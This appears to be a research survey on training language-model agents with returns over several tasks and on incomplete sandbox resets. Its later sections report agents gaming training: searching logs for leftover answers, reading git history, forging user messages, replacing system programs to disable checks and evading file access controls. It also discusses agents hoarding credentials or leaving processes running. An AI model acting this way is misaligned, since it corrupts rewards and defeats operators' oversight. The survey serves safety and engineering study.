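Some researchers now apply the approach of the stock-buying experiment to a series of separate tasks instead of a run of days. They deliberately keep an agent's notes, code or files from one task to the next, and they count the rewards of later tasks when they update the weights. They want the agent to learn to write tools or tests early, which a single-task return would usually discourage.

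For a series of N tasks with rewards r₁ to r_N, work done during task i gets credit for

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(N−i)·r_N,

where γ now discounts whole tasks.

### When a parser pays for itself

Suppose an agent's tasks all involve log files in an awkward format. The agent can spend 20 minutes writing a parser that turns these files into a tidy table. The parser then saves 5 minutes on each later task. Suppose also that each minute spent reduces the reward by one point and that γ is 1. If the agent writes the parser during the first of N tasks, it saves a net 5(N − 1) − 20 minutes over the series.

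| Tasks joined in one return | Later tasks that use the parser | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 2 | −10 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 25 |

Writing the parser takes as much effort as it saves over four later tasks, so it gives a net benefit only from the fifth later task on. Training on series of three tasks would therefore discourage writing it, while training on series of ten would encourage it, even though the parser and the tasks are the same.

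The length of the series also affects when building is worthwhile. In a series of ten tasks, the agent gains by writing the parser in any of the first five, breaks even in the sixth and loses after that. An agent that knew the length should therefore build early and stop towards the end.

Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the series. With γ = 0.6, the savings can never total more than 5 × (0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 7.5 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to write the parser, however many tasks follow. With γ = 0.9, the parser needs six later tasks instead of five to save more time than it takes to write. If only half of the later tasks involve this file format, it needs nine, even without discounting.

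Most of the experiments below reward agents for success but not for speed. Preparing for later tasks therefore increases reward only if it makes success on them more likely. Saving time helps only if the agent would otherwise have run out of time or steps.

### Storing skills and learning to invest

The idea of a return over several episodes is older than language-model agents. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that carries over from step to step. They kept this memory across several episodes in the same environment, so the network could use information from earlier episodes in later ones. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change only once every K episodes, and that maximising reward over all K encourages quick exploration at the start. Researchers call this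 approach meta-reinforcement learning because the slow training produces a network that learns fast by itself.

*Voyager* (2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the game Minecraft and saved the programs that worked in a skill library, from which the agent could fetch them later. In an experiment without the library, none of three runs reached the last of four milestones. But the researchers used GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface and never changed its weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also leaves its language model unchanged, and stores skills as folders of code and instructions. It beat a version with a fixed memory by 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points on two benchmarks. Its designers did train a separate model, but only to pick skills that would work on the task at hand.

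Systems like these can become more capable as their libraries grow, but they don't reward investment. When a skill proves useful, the language model doesn't become more likely to write a good one next time, because its weights aren't updated based on that later benefit.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, provide a rough measure of how much this adds. In their system one model, the executor, solves tasks and never changes. Another model, the curator, edits a collection of skill files after each task. Each training series starts with an empty collection, and the curator's main reward is the executor's average success on every task after the first. With the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B in both roles, they tested the system on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores:

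| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Executor with no stored skills | 47.9% |
| With an untrained curator | 53.1% |
| With a trained curator | 61.2% |

Storing skills added about 5 points, and training the curator added about 8 more. This split is approximate because the trained curator's results had a spread of 4.6 points. The curator's reward also included smaller terms for valid commands, well-written skills and a compact collection, so rewarding later success may not account for all of the 8 points. An untrained but much stronger curator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 50.7%.

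### Three attempts at the same puzzle

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, the closest descendant of *RL²* among language agents. A model with 4 billion weights gets up to three attempts at one task. If it fails, the environment returns to the same starting state, and the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The model starts the next attempt with this reflection and a record of the earlier attempts in its context, and only text carries over. Training credits each action with rewards from the rest of its own attempt and, discounted by γ = 0.6, from later attempts. It also reinforces the reflections.

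For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the same model with conventional algorithms on independent attempts. Both kinds of training used 24 attempts per task for each update. These are the success rates for LaMer and for the strongest conventional method:

| Environment | Method | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Conventional | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% |
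| WebShop, a simulated online shop | Conventional | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Conventional | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% |

In MineSweeper, the LaMer agent does about 8 points worse than the conventional agent on its first attempt and 19 points better by its third. This trade increases the return. If a success counts 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer averages about 0.60 and the conventional agent about 0.54. In Sokoban, LaMer does no worse on the first attempt, perhaps because the whole board is visible from the start and exploring helps less.

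Part of the advantage could come from the reflections rather than the longer return. Reflections alone do little for an untrained model, which solved 9.8% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts when prompted to write them. But the study doesn't include a model that trained with reflections and got credit only within each attempt. When Jiang and colleagues varied γ, a high value such as 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper and values around 0.6 worked best in the other two environments, so a longer horizon isn't always better, even when the designers want the agent to explore.

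### Functions that a later task can call

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, whose agents carry working code between different tasks. This makes SAGE closer to the parser than LaMer is, since LaMer's agents carry lessons about one puzzle. The researchers trained a 32-billion-weight model on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for shopping, music, payments and email. AppWorld's tasks come in scenarios of three with similar instructions. In training, the agent does two tasks from one scenario in a row. It writes functions to do them, and any function that runs without error goes into a library that the agent can use in the next task.

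The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the outcome of each task. If both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first, the reward for each task increases by 1. Writing a function that the second task uses can therefore double the first task's reward.

Wang and colleagues compared this with GRPO training without a library. SAGE's agents completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, against 51.8%, and they used 12.1 steps per task instead of 16.4 and 59% fewer tokens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the SAGE model had first learned to imitate solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Wang and colleagues report that SAGE still did better when the GRPO model had the same head start.)

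In a cleaner test, the trained agent ran without the library. Completed scenarios fell to 54.8% and steps rose to 16.0, so the stored functions probably account for most of the gain in both. Tokens rose only from 1,475 to 1,937, still far below the GRPO agent's 3,613. The shorter output probably came from imitating Claude, because the model had already dropped to 1,340 tokens before reinforcement learning began.

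The bonus for reuse also mattered. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only task outcomes, the agents completed 55.4% of scenarios.

This is also the only one of these studies to compare training on series of different lengths, and agents trained on the longer series did worse. With three tasks joined instead of two, they completed 54.8% of scenarios, and the results varied more. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the first task produces most of the useful functions, which makes the rewards lopsided, and because later tasks start from increasingly different libraries, which makes the group comparison noisier. The form of the reward may also have contributed. A function's author earns at most 1 extra however many later tasks use the function, so the third task adds another chance to earn the bonus but doesn't increase the bonus for a function that helps twice.

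SAGE's bonus rewards reuse of a function, regardless of how much time the reuse saves. In a series of two tasks, the parser wastes 15 minutes overall, but the bonus would still reward writing it if both tasks succeeded and the second used it. A reward of this kind can teach an agent to prepare more than the series justifies.

### Notes that pass between different tasks

*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives separate credit for solving a task and for preparing for later ones. It joins three related tasks, ordered roughly from easy to hard, and passes a single document of advice between them. The model rewrites the document after each task except the last. Actions taken while solving a task get credit only for that task, while the rewriting gets credit only for the discounted rewards of the tasks that follow. Under these rules, an agent would learn to describe a parser in its notes,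 but it would get no credit for spending 20 minutes of the current task writing one for later.

On ALFWorld, the model trained with SkillRise completed 85.9% of tasks, against 79.7% for GRPO with the same number of task attempts per update. Lu and colleagues also trained a version on the same three-task series without the document. By the end of training, its reward was about 3 points lower than SkillRise's, while GRPO's was more than 6 points lower. The document therefore accounted for only about half of SkillRise's advantage over GRPO in training, and the rest must have come from something else, such as the grouping and ordering of the tasks.

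The trained model also did better in longer series. When Lu and colleagues divided the same test tasks into series of different lengths, its success rate was 83.6% in series of two and 87.5% in series of six. Models trained on single tasks did not improve steadily as the series got longer. These tests changed the length of the series only after training, so they measure how well the model uses more experience, not how much more preparation it would learn if the return in training covered more tasks.

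*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits both solving a task and updating the notes with the average reward of the current task and all later ones, so an agent can also earn credit for exploring during a task. In one of the paper's games, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it. It moves with four buttons, A to D, and each new environment assigns the four directions to the buttons at random. A series has four tasks in one environment, and only the agent's notes carry over between tasks.

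| Position in the series | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| First task, no notes | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth task, with notes | 28% | 76% |

The first task serves as a baseline without persistence, because the agent can't yet know what the buttons do. Training widened the gap between the first and fourth tasks from 10 points to 31. The improvement also held on larger maps and in series of eight tasks.

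Chen and colleagues built this game because ordinary tasks may not reward preparation. They warn that if an agent can get full marks on each task from scratch, training on a series may turn into ordinary training on separate tasks. Something similar happened when they tested the trained model on simulated computer-terminal jobs. Its overall results improved, but it did no better on later jobs than on earlier ones, probably because the jobs in a series had little in common. In the parser calculation, N − 1 should therefore count only the later tasks that can use the parser. If every task had a different file format, that count would be zero and the agent would have no reason to write the parser.

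How the algorithm divides the credit also matters. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues gave every part of a series the same total reward, and the model did not learn the button game effectively. Designers can therefore lengthen a series only so far by adding up more rewards, because a single total gives little information about which piece of work, if any, led to higher rewards later.

### Files in a working folder

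The agents in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* have the most realistic workspace of the group. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) give them a command line and a private folder. When the conversation grows too long, or one part of a task ends, the system prompts the agent to save a short continuation file, then clears the conversation but keeps the folder. In the shopping environment, the agent makes six purchases in a row, and a later request may depend on a preference that only an earlier one revealed. Luo and colleagues count all six purchases as one episode, though another designer might have counted each as its own. The other three environments involve long single tasks in software repair, online research and building predictive models.

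Training applies the task reward to the whole series of actions, including the text of every file the agent wrote, with no bonus for taking notes. Average success across the four environments rose from 17.4% to 54.4%, and success in the shopping environment rose from 11.6% to 97.1%.

Luo and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- They left the agent's memory-writing out of the policy updates and trained on everything else as before. Average success was 21.1%, hardly better than without training.
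- They trained an agent that could keep only the continuation file. It averaged 41.8%.
- They blanked the fully trained agent's saved files the first time the conversation was cleared. Success fell by 14.1 points. Swapping in files from an unrelated task cost 11.5 points.

The 21.1% result is the clearest evidence in these studies that storage alone is not enough. That agent had the same folder and tasks, but its training did not depend on how useful its notes were. The results with blanked files confirm that the notes' contents mattered, not just the habit of writing them.

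The agents still made little voluntary use of the folder. Luo and colleagues found that agents stored something beyond the required file, read it back and used it in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last quarter. Files were also not necessary for doing well at shopping, where a rival method that trained the model to summarise its own conversation did just as well, with 97.5%. That method's average over all four environments was lower, at 48.0%.

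### Good habits and possible stockpiles

The case for this kind of training is that much good engineering, such as writing tests and documentation and keeping folders tidy, takes time now and helps only later. An agent that trains on isolated tasks has little reason to do this work unless a designer thinks of each habit and rewards it separately. A return over a series of tasks rewards whatever turns out to help. It can also discourage mess, since a broken script that interferes with the next task lowers the return.

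Rewarding an agent across a series of tasks can also teach it to prepare for needs it doesn't yet know about. *Librarian Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that organises a collection of documents before anyone asks a question about them. The trained model produced a broader and more coherent set of files than the untrained one. In one case, the files lacked a detail needed to answer a question, and the agent answering it followed a link in the files to the original document.

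The concern is that the same return rewards anything that raises later scores, which could include a saved password, a spare account or a server left running, as well as a parser. The agent may lose nothing by keeping these things. A password with a 1% chance of saving 20 minutes on a later task saves 0.2 minutes on average. The security risk falls on somebody else and isn't counted in the reward. Longer series make this worse, because each added task is another one where a hoarded resource might be useful. Whether the habit would outlast the series and grow into a broader motive is a separate question.

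Some of these systems do restrain hoarding, mostly to keep the stored material usable:

- Ouyang and colleagues reward the curator for a collection that is small compared with the text it has read.
- *EASE* (2026), which trains a curator on series of ten tasks, has a similar term, but with a weight of only 0.05.
- *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) admits tools to a shared pool only after they pass a test, and throws out the weaker ones as the pool fills.
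- Luo and colleagues cap the size of the continuation file, cut the sandbox off from the network, and delete the folder and its processes when the episode ends.

*SEARL* (2026), by contrast, rewards the agent for creating a tool in the required format. The agent gets this reward whether or not the tool is used later, so it has some incentive to create unnecessary tools.

None of these studies measured whether agents gather more files, access or computing power than their tasks need. The closest measure is Wang and colleagues' count of stored functions. Their untrained model stored more functions than the SAGE-trained one but used fewer of them, so rewarding later use made the agent more selective. This is weak evidence against hoarding, because the bonus went only to functions that a later task used, and the count covered code, not accounts or machines.

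A direct test would offer agents something they could keep but didn't need, such as a spare login or extra disk space, and vary how many tasks remained. An agent that had learned to invest sensibly should prepare less as fewer tasks remain. If it had trained on series of ten tasks and then found out that the current task was the last, it should not write the parser or take the login.

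## Engineering reports on incomplete resets in agent sandboxes

In those experiments, notes and files carried over from one task to the next by design. Most training systems are instead meant to give every attempt a clean start. Engineers who run such systems have published several reports on how they do this, and these are the best public evidence of what goes wrong in practice. However, the reports deal mainly with speed and cost, and tend to mention leftover state or resources only where they caused trouble.

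### How deleting one layer resets a container

A container's files lie in a stack of layers. The lower layers are read-only, and many containers can share them. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek use three kinds of read-only layer: a base image with the operating system and programming languages, a workspace with the task's code, and toolkits such as the software that runs the agent. Each container has its own writable layer on top. The operating system presents the stack to the agent as one set of folders. If two layers hold a file with the same name and location, the agent sees the upper layer's version.

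When an agent edits a file from a lower layer, the system copies the file into the writable layer and edits the copy, leaving the lower layer unchanged. If the agent deletes the file, the system hides it by adding a marker to the writable layer. New files go into the writable layer too. In the earlier calendar example, the corrected date function, the installed library and the agent's note would all be in this layer, so deleting it would remove all three. Docker's *Storage drivers*, a guide to the best-known container software, confirms that the writable layer does not outlast its container.

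This method resets files well because nobody has to work out what the agent changed. By contrast, *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring sandboxes, reports that the agent frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands use git to reset only the repository.

DeepSeek's engineers adopted separate layers mainly to save work. In one week, their containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces. If each combination had its own complete image, updating one tool would require rebuilding every image that contained it. With layers, they rebuild only the tool. This arrangement also allows a clean reset of most files with almost no extra work, which may be why the reports cover it so briefly.

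### What deleting the layer misses

Operators can attach a folder from outside the stack, known as a volume or mount. Anything an agent writes there survives the container. Read-only mounts prevent this, and *LEGO-RL* supplies its agent software and grading tools through them. But some programs expect to write into their own installation folder, as Python does when it stores compiled code. Huang and colleagues give this conflict as one reason for stacking their toolkits as layers, so that such writes go to the writable layer and are deleted with it. Making the mounted folder writable would also have prevented the write errors, but files written in one container would then have been present in later ones.

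Machines also cache packages and image data to avoid downloading them again. Agents can't leave notes for each other in a read-only image cache, though the cache can fill a disk. A package cache that agents can write to is riskier, as is any other shared service, such as the registry where OpenAI's agents left files.

DeepSeek's platform saves the output of each command so that the training program can collect it later. When one agent ran a command that prints without end, the saved output grew to tens of gigabytes. Such records can outlast the container if they are stored outside its layers. If they are stored inside it, the agent may learn things from them that it was not supposed to know.

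Even a new container can inherit settings that depend on what else is running. Amazon manages its containers with Kubernetes, which by default can give each new container variables that describe other services. Yan and colleagues turn this feature off.

A "pre-warmed" container, meaning one started in advance, can be either unused or reused. Amazon's optional pool holds running containers that no agent has used, so they contain nothing from an earlier attempt. DeepSeek also runs short programs, such as solutions to programming-contest problems, in pre-created containers that it reuses. After each program, the system does what Huang and colleagues call a "best-effort cleanup". If a program wrote a file somewhere the cleanup doesn't cover, the next program in that container could find it. A model in training wrote both programs, so its policy would have shaped what was left behind.

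Amazon is stricter about resetting the grading sandboxes it reuses. Its software records each new sandbox's repository, installed packages, system and home folders, environment variables, time zone and running processes. After each grading, it restores all of these or deletes the sandbox. The engineers chose these items because they had seen graders change them. The reset could still miss a kind of change they had never seen, which is presumably why they also retire any sandbox whose verdict contradicts an earlier grading.

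Another way to save time is to prepare one environment, save its full running state and restore a copy for each attempt, as *DeltaBox* describes. Every attempt then starts from the same state, including anything left over in the saved environment.

### The cost of starting clean

A training run needs many sandboxes at once, and one DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000. At Amazon, requests averaged 1.8 per second over one group of runs but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. Each new container also needs a network address and a place on some machine, so creation can stall even when plenty of computing power is left.

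Copying files also takes time. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten machines. The tasks took over an hour when each machine had to download complete images first, and about 35 minutes when containers fetched only the parts they used. In the images the researchers sampled, programs read only 4% to 13% of the data. Improvements like this make clean starts faster, which reduces the temptation to reuse sandboxes.

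The incentive to reuse a sandbox depends on how long an attempt lasts. In 3,699 training attempts with *LEGO-RL*, setting up the sandbox took 22 seconds on average, or 2.3% of the total time, while the agent's own work took 91%. Reusing sandboxes would therefore save a coding team very little time on average, although the slowest 1% of setups took more than four and a half minutes. When attempts are short, setup can take most of the time. *CUA-Sandbox* reports that for eight simulated desktops in ordinary Docker containers, preparation took about 21 of the 27 seconds that a batch lasted.

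### Answers that builders leave behind

Deleting the writable layer returns a container to its template, so it can't remove anything that was already in the template. At DeepSeek, the sandboxes that builder agents prepare become templates for training, so every later attempt starts with whatever the builder left in its writable layer. If that includes a reference answer, the answer will be there after each reset, even when the reset works correctly.

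Huang and colleagues remove such residue before they save a sandbox, and they also give builders and trainees separate accounts. Before training, Amazon's software checks that the reference repair passes the tests and that an empty repair fails. This would catch corrected code that a builder had left in place, because the empty repair would then pass, but it wouldn't detect an answer in a separate file. The check rejected two tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, though Yan and colleagues don't attribute either to residue. It takes only about 4 to 8 minutes of one container's time per task.

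DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's files and communication channels for leftover answers, and read its logs. Some tried to forge messages from the user, or to replace a system program so that checks would no longer work. Agents also looked outside the sandbox for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write, using package services they had legitimate access to.

The engineers responded with access controls. One set of rules limits which files and channels an agent's processes can read or write, even when the agent has full administrator rights inside the sandbox. Another gives each sandbox a list of the network services it may use, which the training software can change between stages of the task. These rules block access to leftover state without removing it. They can also stop an agent from writing a note into the platform's files. Engineers can only write rules for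 access routes they know about.

After the file rules were in place, one agent tried to get around them through a low-level feature of the file system, which damaged the file system's records and forced it to shut down. An agent's search for a leftover answer can therefore do more harm than finding one. Huang and colleagues say that their controls address only part of the problem, and their experiments measure speed and memory use, not how well the controls work.

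Amazon's experience suggests that such controls need their own tests. In one check, all six containers labeled to block internet access could still reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software acted on the label. In another, an unrelated container could run commands inside the sandboxes. Yan and colleagues point out that someone with this access to a grading sandbox could change its files and the reward. Each sandbox now requires its own access token, and the software applies the label only if it also installs the block.

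DeepSeek's account is good evidence that agents search for leftovers during training and evaluation, but weaker evidence of carry-over between episodes. An answer in a log might come from the platform, the agent that built the environment or an earlier attempt. DeepSeek does not distinguish between these sources or report how many searches succeeded.

### New sandboxes, shared programs and used phones

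Other teams have made quite different choices about what each attempt should get. Huawei researchers worked on both the strictest and the loosest of these designs:

| System | New for each attempt | Shared with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *LEGO-RL* | The whole sandbox | Read-only tools and the service that loads images |
| *CUA-Sandbox* | Databases, user files, browser profiles and similar data | Running copies of the applications |
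| Beechey and colleagues' phones | Only the return to the home screen | Anything that earlier attempts left since the last hard reset |

#### A new sandbox every time

*LEGO-RL* prevents most leaks between attempts by giving each one a new sandbox. However, each new sandbox still contained the repository's git history, because the history came with the task. Before the system had defences, agents read this history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and downloaded the published fix in 1.9% of cases. The system now collapses the history into a single saved version while the agent works and restores the full history for grading. A separate process that the agent can't modify controls the network.

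The new sandboxes still depend on shared components. The service that loads images on demand originally ran a separate background process for each image, and these processes accumulated on the machines. The developers switched to one shared process, accepting less isolation between images in return for lower overhead. Even this design therefore leaves a process running between attempts, though nothing suggests that agents have exploited it.

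#### Private data in a shared program

*CUA-Sandbox* notes that two agents shopping on copies of the same website need separate carts but not separate web servers. It keeps one server running and directs each agent's requests to that agent's own database, session and cache. The designers first list all changeable data that could affect what an agent sees or how it scores. The system stores each agent's changes to databases and user files privately, on top of a shared original. It gives each agent its own caches and search indexes, which it may rebuild, and recreates temporary items such as display connections. If the designers can't safely separate some part of an application, each environment gets a private copy of that part.

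Two environments must never be able to write to the same place. This is hard to ensure for programs that hold data in memory. For example, if a document is still open in a word processor, one agent's unsaved text could carry over into the next session even after the system has replaced the file on disk.

A reset has four steps:

1. The system stops accepting new requests for the environment.
2. It waits for current requests and background work to finish.
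3. It prepares clean data for the next attempt.
4. It switches all the connections to the clean data at once.

The developers stress-tested this procedure 100 times. It never mixed old data with new, and it rejected all 100 requests that arrived while the environment was closed. When they skipped the waiting step and switched directly, old and new data mixed in all 100 trials, which is convincing evidence that the waiting step prevents mixing. But the test covered successive versions of one environment, so it doesn't establish whether one agent's changes can reach another agent's environment. A separate experiment on managing data outside the database couldn't reveal such a leak either, because its task only read data. The developers acknowledge that they still need to test isolation with more varied write operations.

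The developers also compared success rates with ordinary Docker containers, using four models on three benchmarks. Success rates were higher in *CUA-Sandbox* in all twelve comparisons. Most of the gaps were small, but one model solved 34.4% of desktop tasks, compared with 24.4% in Docker. The developers take the results as evidence that sharing programs preserves performance. They may be right, but if the two systems were equivalent, Docker should have scored higher in some of the comparisons. One possible explanation is that the scoring counts unresolved environment errors as failures, which would lower the score of whichever system breaks down more often. Helpful state left over from earlier runs would also raise success rates. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

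The training comparison is more reassuring. The researchers trained the same small model under each system, then tested both versions in the same set-up. The version from *CUA-Sandbox* scored 13.1% against 12.9% on one web benchmark and 26.0% against 25.5% on desktop tasks, and both versions scored 27.0% on another web benchmark. If the model had learned to rely on leftovers in the shared programs, it should have done worse in a clean test. However, reinforcement learning covered only 1,600 tasks, once each with eight attempts, which may have been too little for a rare shortcut to become common.

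With this design, resetting one forum site was about seven times faster than with the conventional method, but resetting one shopping site was only 3% faster. For the shopping site, that speedup would hardly justify the extra risk, although the much lower memory use might.

#### Phones that stay a little dirty

Beechey and colleagues accept leftovers between hard resets as useful practice, but they also have the agent do some of the cleaning. Besides the tidying phase mentioned earlier, a task can begin with a phase in which the agent sets up what it needs. The agent must complete each phase before moving to the next. In a trial with eight tasks, one had a set-up phase and four had a tidying phase. Success on the main tasks was about the same with or without these phases.

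Robotics researchers took a similar view long before anyone trained agents on phones. If a robot arm knocks a block off the table, somebody has to put it back before the next attempt, and these resets soon take more labour than any other part of the experiment. In reset-free learning, the robot carries on from wherever the last attempt ended. Often it also learns a second policy that returns the objects to a suitable starting position, much like the tidying phase on the phones. Researchers hope that a robot that has practised from many untidy positions will cope better with a real kitchen than one that has always started from the same position.

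That hope is reasonable for disorder that makes a task harder, but less so for leftovers that make it easier. If the last attempt left a drawer open, the task of opening it is already done, and a phone can contain a lot of finished work from earlier attempts. If the task is to create a file that already exists, the scoring system has to detect that the current attempt didn't create it. On the phones, another language model does the scoring, and its judgments matched those of human judges about 90% of the time. It receives the attempt's full history of screens and actions, which should help in such cases.

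None of the six investigations that Beechey and colleagues report compares agents trained on used phones with agents trained on clean ones, so their work doesn't test the claim that leftovers make agents more robust. A fair test would train one agent in each condition and then try both on clean phones and on phones that other people had used.

The researchers also found that when a crash cut an episode short, the agent learned faster if the algorithm assumed no further reward than if it estimated future reward. They chose the first setting for stability, but it also removes the extra credit an agent could otherwise get for having a useful cache in place at the cutoff. So although the phones carry over more state than the other designs, under this setting the algorithm gives the agent no credit for benefits to later episodes.

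### What a sandbox error rate includes

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers had frequent training crashes and slow progress with the previous version. They first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit of early attempts then found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. After repairs, the rate of wrong feedback from sandboxes fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

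Timeouts had invalidated 6–7% of attempts, because disks full of container images slowed everything down. Wrong settings had corrupted the test results of another 6–7%, because variables from the sandbox's start-up overrode the proper ones. If the two faults rarely affected the same attempt, they account for 12 to 14 of the 16 percentage points and leave 2 to 4 for everything else. The report doesn't describe any of its faults as a leak between episodes, so the fall from 16% to 2% doesn't measure a fall in leaks.

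The full disks were still a kind of carry-over, because images stayed on the machines after the attempts that needed them had ended and slowed down later attempts. The fix was to delete images sooner if later steps were unlikely to need them. This carry-over mostly did not depend on the agent's policy, since the choice of tasks determined which images the machines downloaded. An agent could not have benefited from the leftover images, but it still got wrong feedback because of them.

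An audit that looks for failures also misses leftovers that supply the answer, because those attempts are recorded as successes. A team could reduce its error rate to zero and still be rewarding agents for finding old files. Engineering reports therefore likely over-represent leftovers that break attempts, since these stop a training run and lead someone to investigate.

The reports show that resets are often incomplete, that agents take advantage of some of what remains, and that engineers have practical ways to block many of the routes. They rarely measure how much reward came from leftovers. For example, the rates at which agents read git history under *LEGO-RL* don't show how much the agents gained from reading it. In the *Arctic-SWE* run described earlier, attempts that looked through the history scored 0.30 higher than those that didn't. If the same difference applied under *LEGO-RL*,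 reading the history would have added between 0.01 and 0.06 to the average reward. This is only a rough guess, because the 0.30 comes from a different system and the agents may have searched more often on tasks that were easier anyway. There is no comparable number for files that earlier agents left behind.

Tests that compare fresh and used sandboxes could reveal leftovers, as long as everything else stays the same. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference repairs in SWE-bench Verified under several execution conditions, and 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. A used sandbox with different network rules from the fresh one could therefore appear to contain a leftover when it doesn't.

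Keeping logs of each attempt would also help. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that SWE-bench publishes logs of the attempts behind its leaderboard. After people learned that agents could exploit the git history, others used these logs to assess how far this had affected the results. Training teams could use their own logs to assess the effect of leftover files. They would need to find the files that an attempt read but that neither the template nor the attempt itself had supplied, then rerun the same tasks without those files.

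## Long-lived sandboxes and background processes

A search for leftover files would miss a program that is still running. When an agent runs an ordinary command, such as a test, the shell (the program that accepts typed commands) waits for it to finish. If the agent instead starts a server in the background, the shell is ready for the next command immediately, while the server keeps running. The running program, or process, uses memory and keeps its files open. A server also occupies a port, a numbered address where other programs can reach it. Two servers normally can't use the same port at the same time, so a forgotten server can prevent a new one from starting on that port.

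A process runs from code it has already loaded into memory. If a reset restores the original source file, a server that loaded an edited version will usually keep running the edited version.

### What stops a process

Whether a background process stops depends on what ends, and on whether the process has detached itself from the shell that started it. On Linux, the usual outcomes are:

| Event | Ordinary background server | Detached server |
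|---|---|---|
| The command that started it returns | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| The shell closes | Often stops | Keeps running |
| Software kills the shell's process group | Stops if it belongs to the group | Keeps running |
| The operator pauses the container | Freezes, and can resume | Freezes, and can resume |
| The operator stops the container | Stops | Stops |
| The operator destroys the virtual machine | Stops | Stops |

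A process group is a set of related processes that a single signal can stop. Standard commands let a program leave its group, because people often want a server to keep running after they log out, so an agent's use of such a command is weak evidence that it wanted to avoid being shut down.

At DeepSeek, a sandbox can have several shell sessions open at once. When a session ends, the platform kills its process tree, meaning the shell and all the programs descended from it. A detached server could keep running if the platform finds the tree by following parent-child links between processes. The sandbox ends when the training software stops it or when a time limit runs out. Huang and colleagues give an example with an idle limit of 300 seconds. The limit is useful if a request to stop the sandbox gets lost.

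Stopping a container ends its processes but may leave behind a file that starts them again. For example, if an agent adds its server to a start-up script, the server can run again when the operators restart the container or create a new one from a template of its saved files.

### Pausing an episode and saving it

Designers keep processes alive during an episode because many tasks need them. An agent repairing a website has to run the site to test it, and a long build can continue while the agent reads code. But sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model's next action. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity requested for them, and they still occupy memory while they wait.

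The wait can be much longer when other work takes over the GPUs (the chips that run the model), which happens routinely at DeepSeek. The training software then has the platform pause every sandbox in the interrupted job. For a container, the platform freezes all the processes and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine, it saves the memory and running state in a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next request to the sandbox resumes it automatically, so a test server can continue from where it was, even if its microVM was shut down.

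Huang and colleagues note that an episode may also stop before an update to the model's weights and resume after it. One version of the policy could therefore start a server that a later version uses in the same episode.

Some snapshots save the disk but not running processes. DeepSeek's builder agents create new training environments from snapshots of this kind, so a running server would not carry over, although any start-up script for it would.

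Pausing works when the operators know an interruption is coming. Belayer, the recovery system mentioned earlier, handles sudden failures such as a container crash. Between two of the agent's actions, it freezes the container, copies the writable layer and saves the state of the running processes. It treats this checkpoint as usable only if both parts are complete, and stores it with the text the model had seen by then. After a failure, Belayer creates a new container from the original image and restores the files, then the processes.

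Saving a checkpoint takes time, so Belayer does it while the model is writing its next response. It saves one when

p · C ≥ O,

where p is the chance of a failure at the next step, C is the time it would take to redo the work since the last checkpoint, and O is the delay that the checkpoint is expected to cause. If p is 1% and C is 300 seconds, for example, a checkpoint is worth up to 3 seconds of delay.

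Zhou and colleagues made containers fail at 1% of steps. Restarting the affected episodes from the beginning lengthened the rollout stage by 48.7% on average, while recovering them with Belayer lengthened it by 1.5%. They also interrupted scripted sequences of six actions at random moments. In all 593 trials where the failure occurred while a sequence was running, the recovered files and process state matched those of an uninterrupted run. This is strong evidence that Belayer works for the actions they tested, but real agents also leave network connections open and use programs whose state is harder to save.

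Belayer deletes its checkpoints at the end of the rollout. If a team kept one and started another episode from it, that episode would inherit the running processes along with the files.

### Why repeating commands can duplicate their effects

Keeping a list of the agent's commands and rerunning them in a new sandbox after a failure works for commands that have the same result however often they run, such as setting a value to 5, but not for commands that add something. If an agent adds ten test users to a database and the connection fails before it gets a reply, the training software can't tell whether the command added all, some or none of them. Repeating the command in the same sandbox may leave twenty users in the database, and a check that expects ten will then fail a correct solution.

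Starting again from a clean sandbox avoids the duplicates but can still give a different result because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a command's effect may depend on something like the time of day. The text the model has already read would then no longer match the sandbox. Belayer therefore returns the files, processes and text to the same earlier moment, and the model generates new actions from there.

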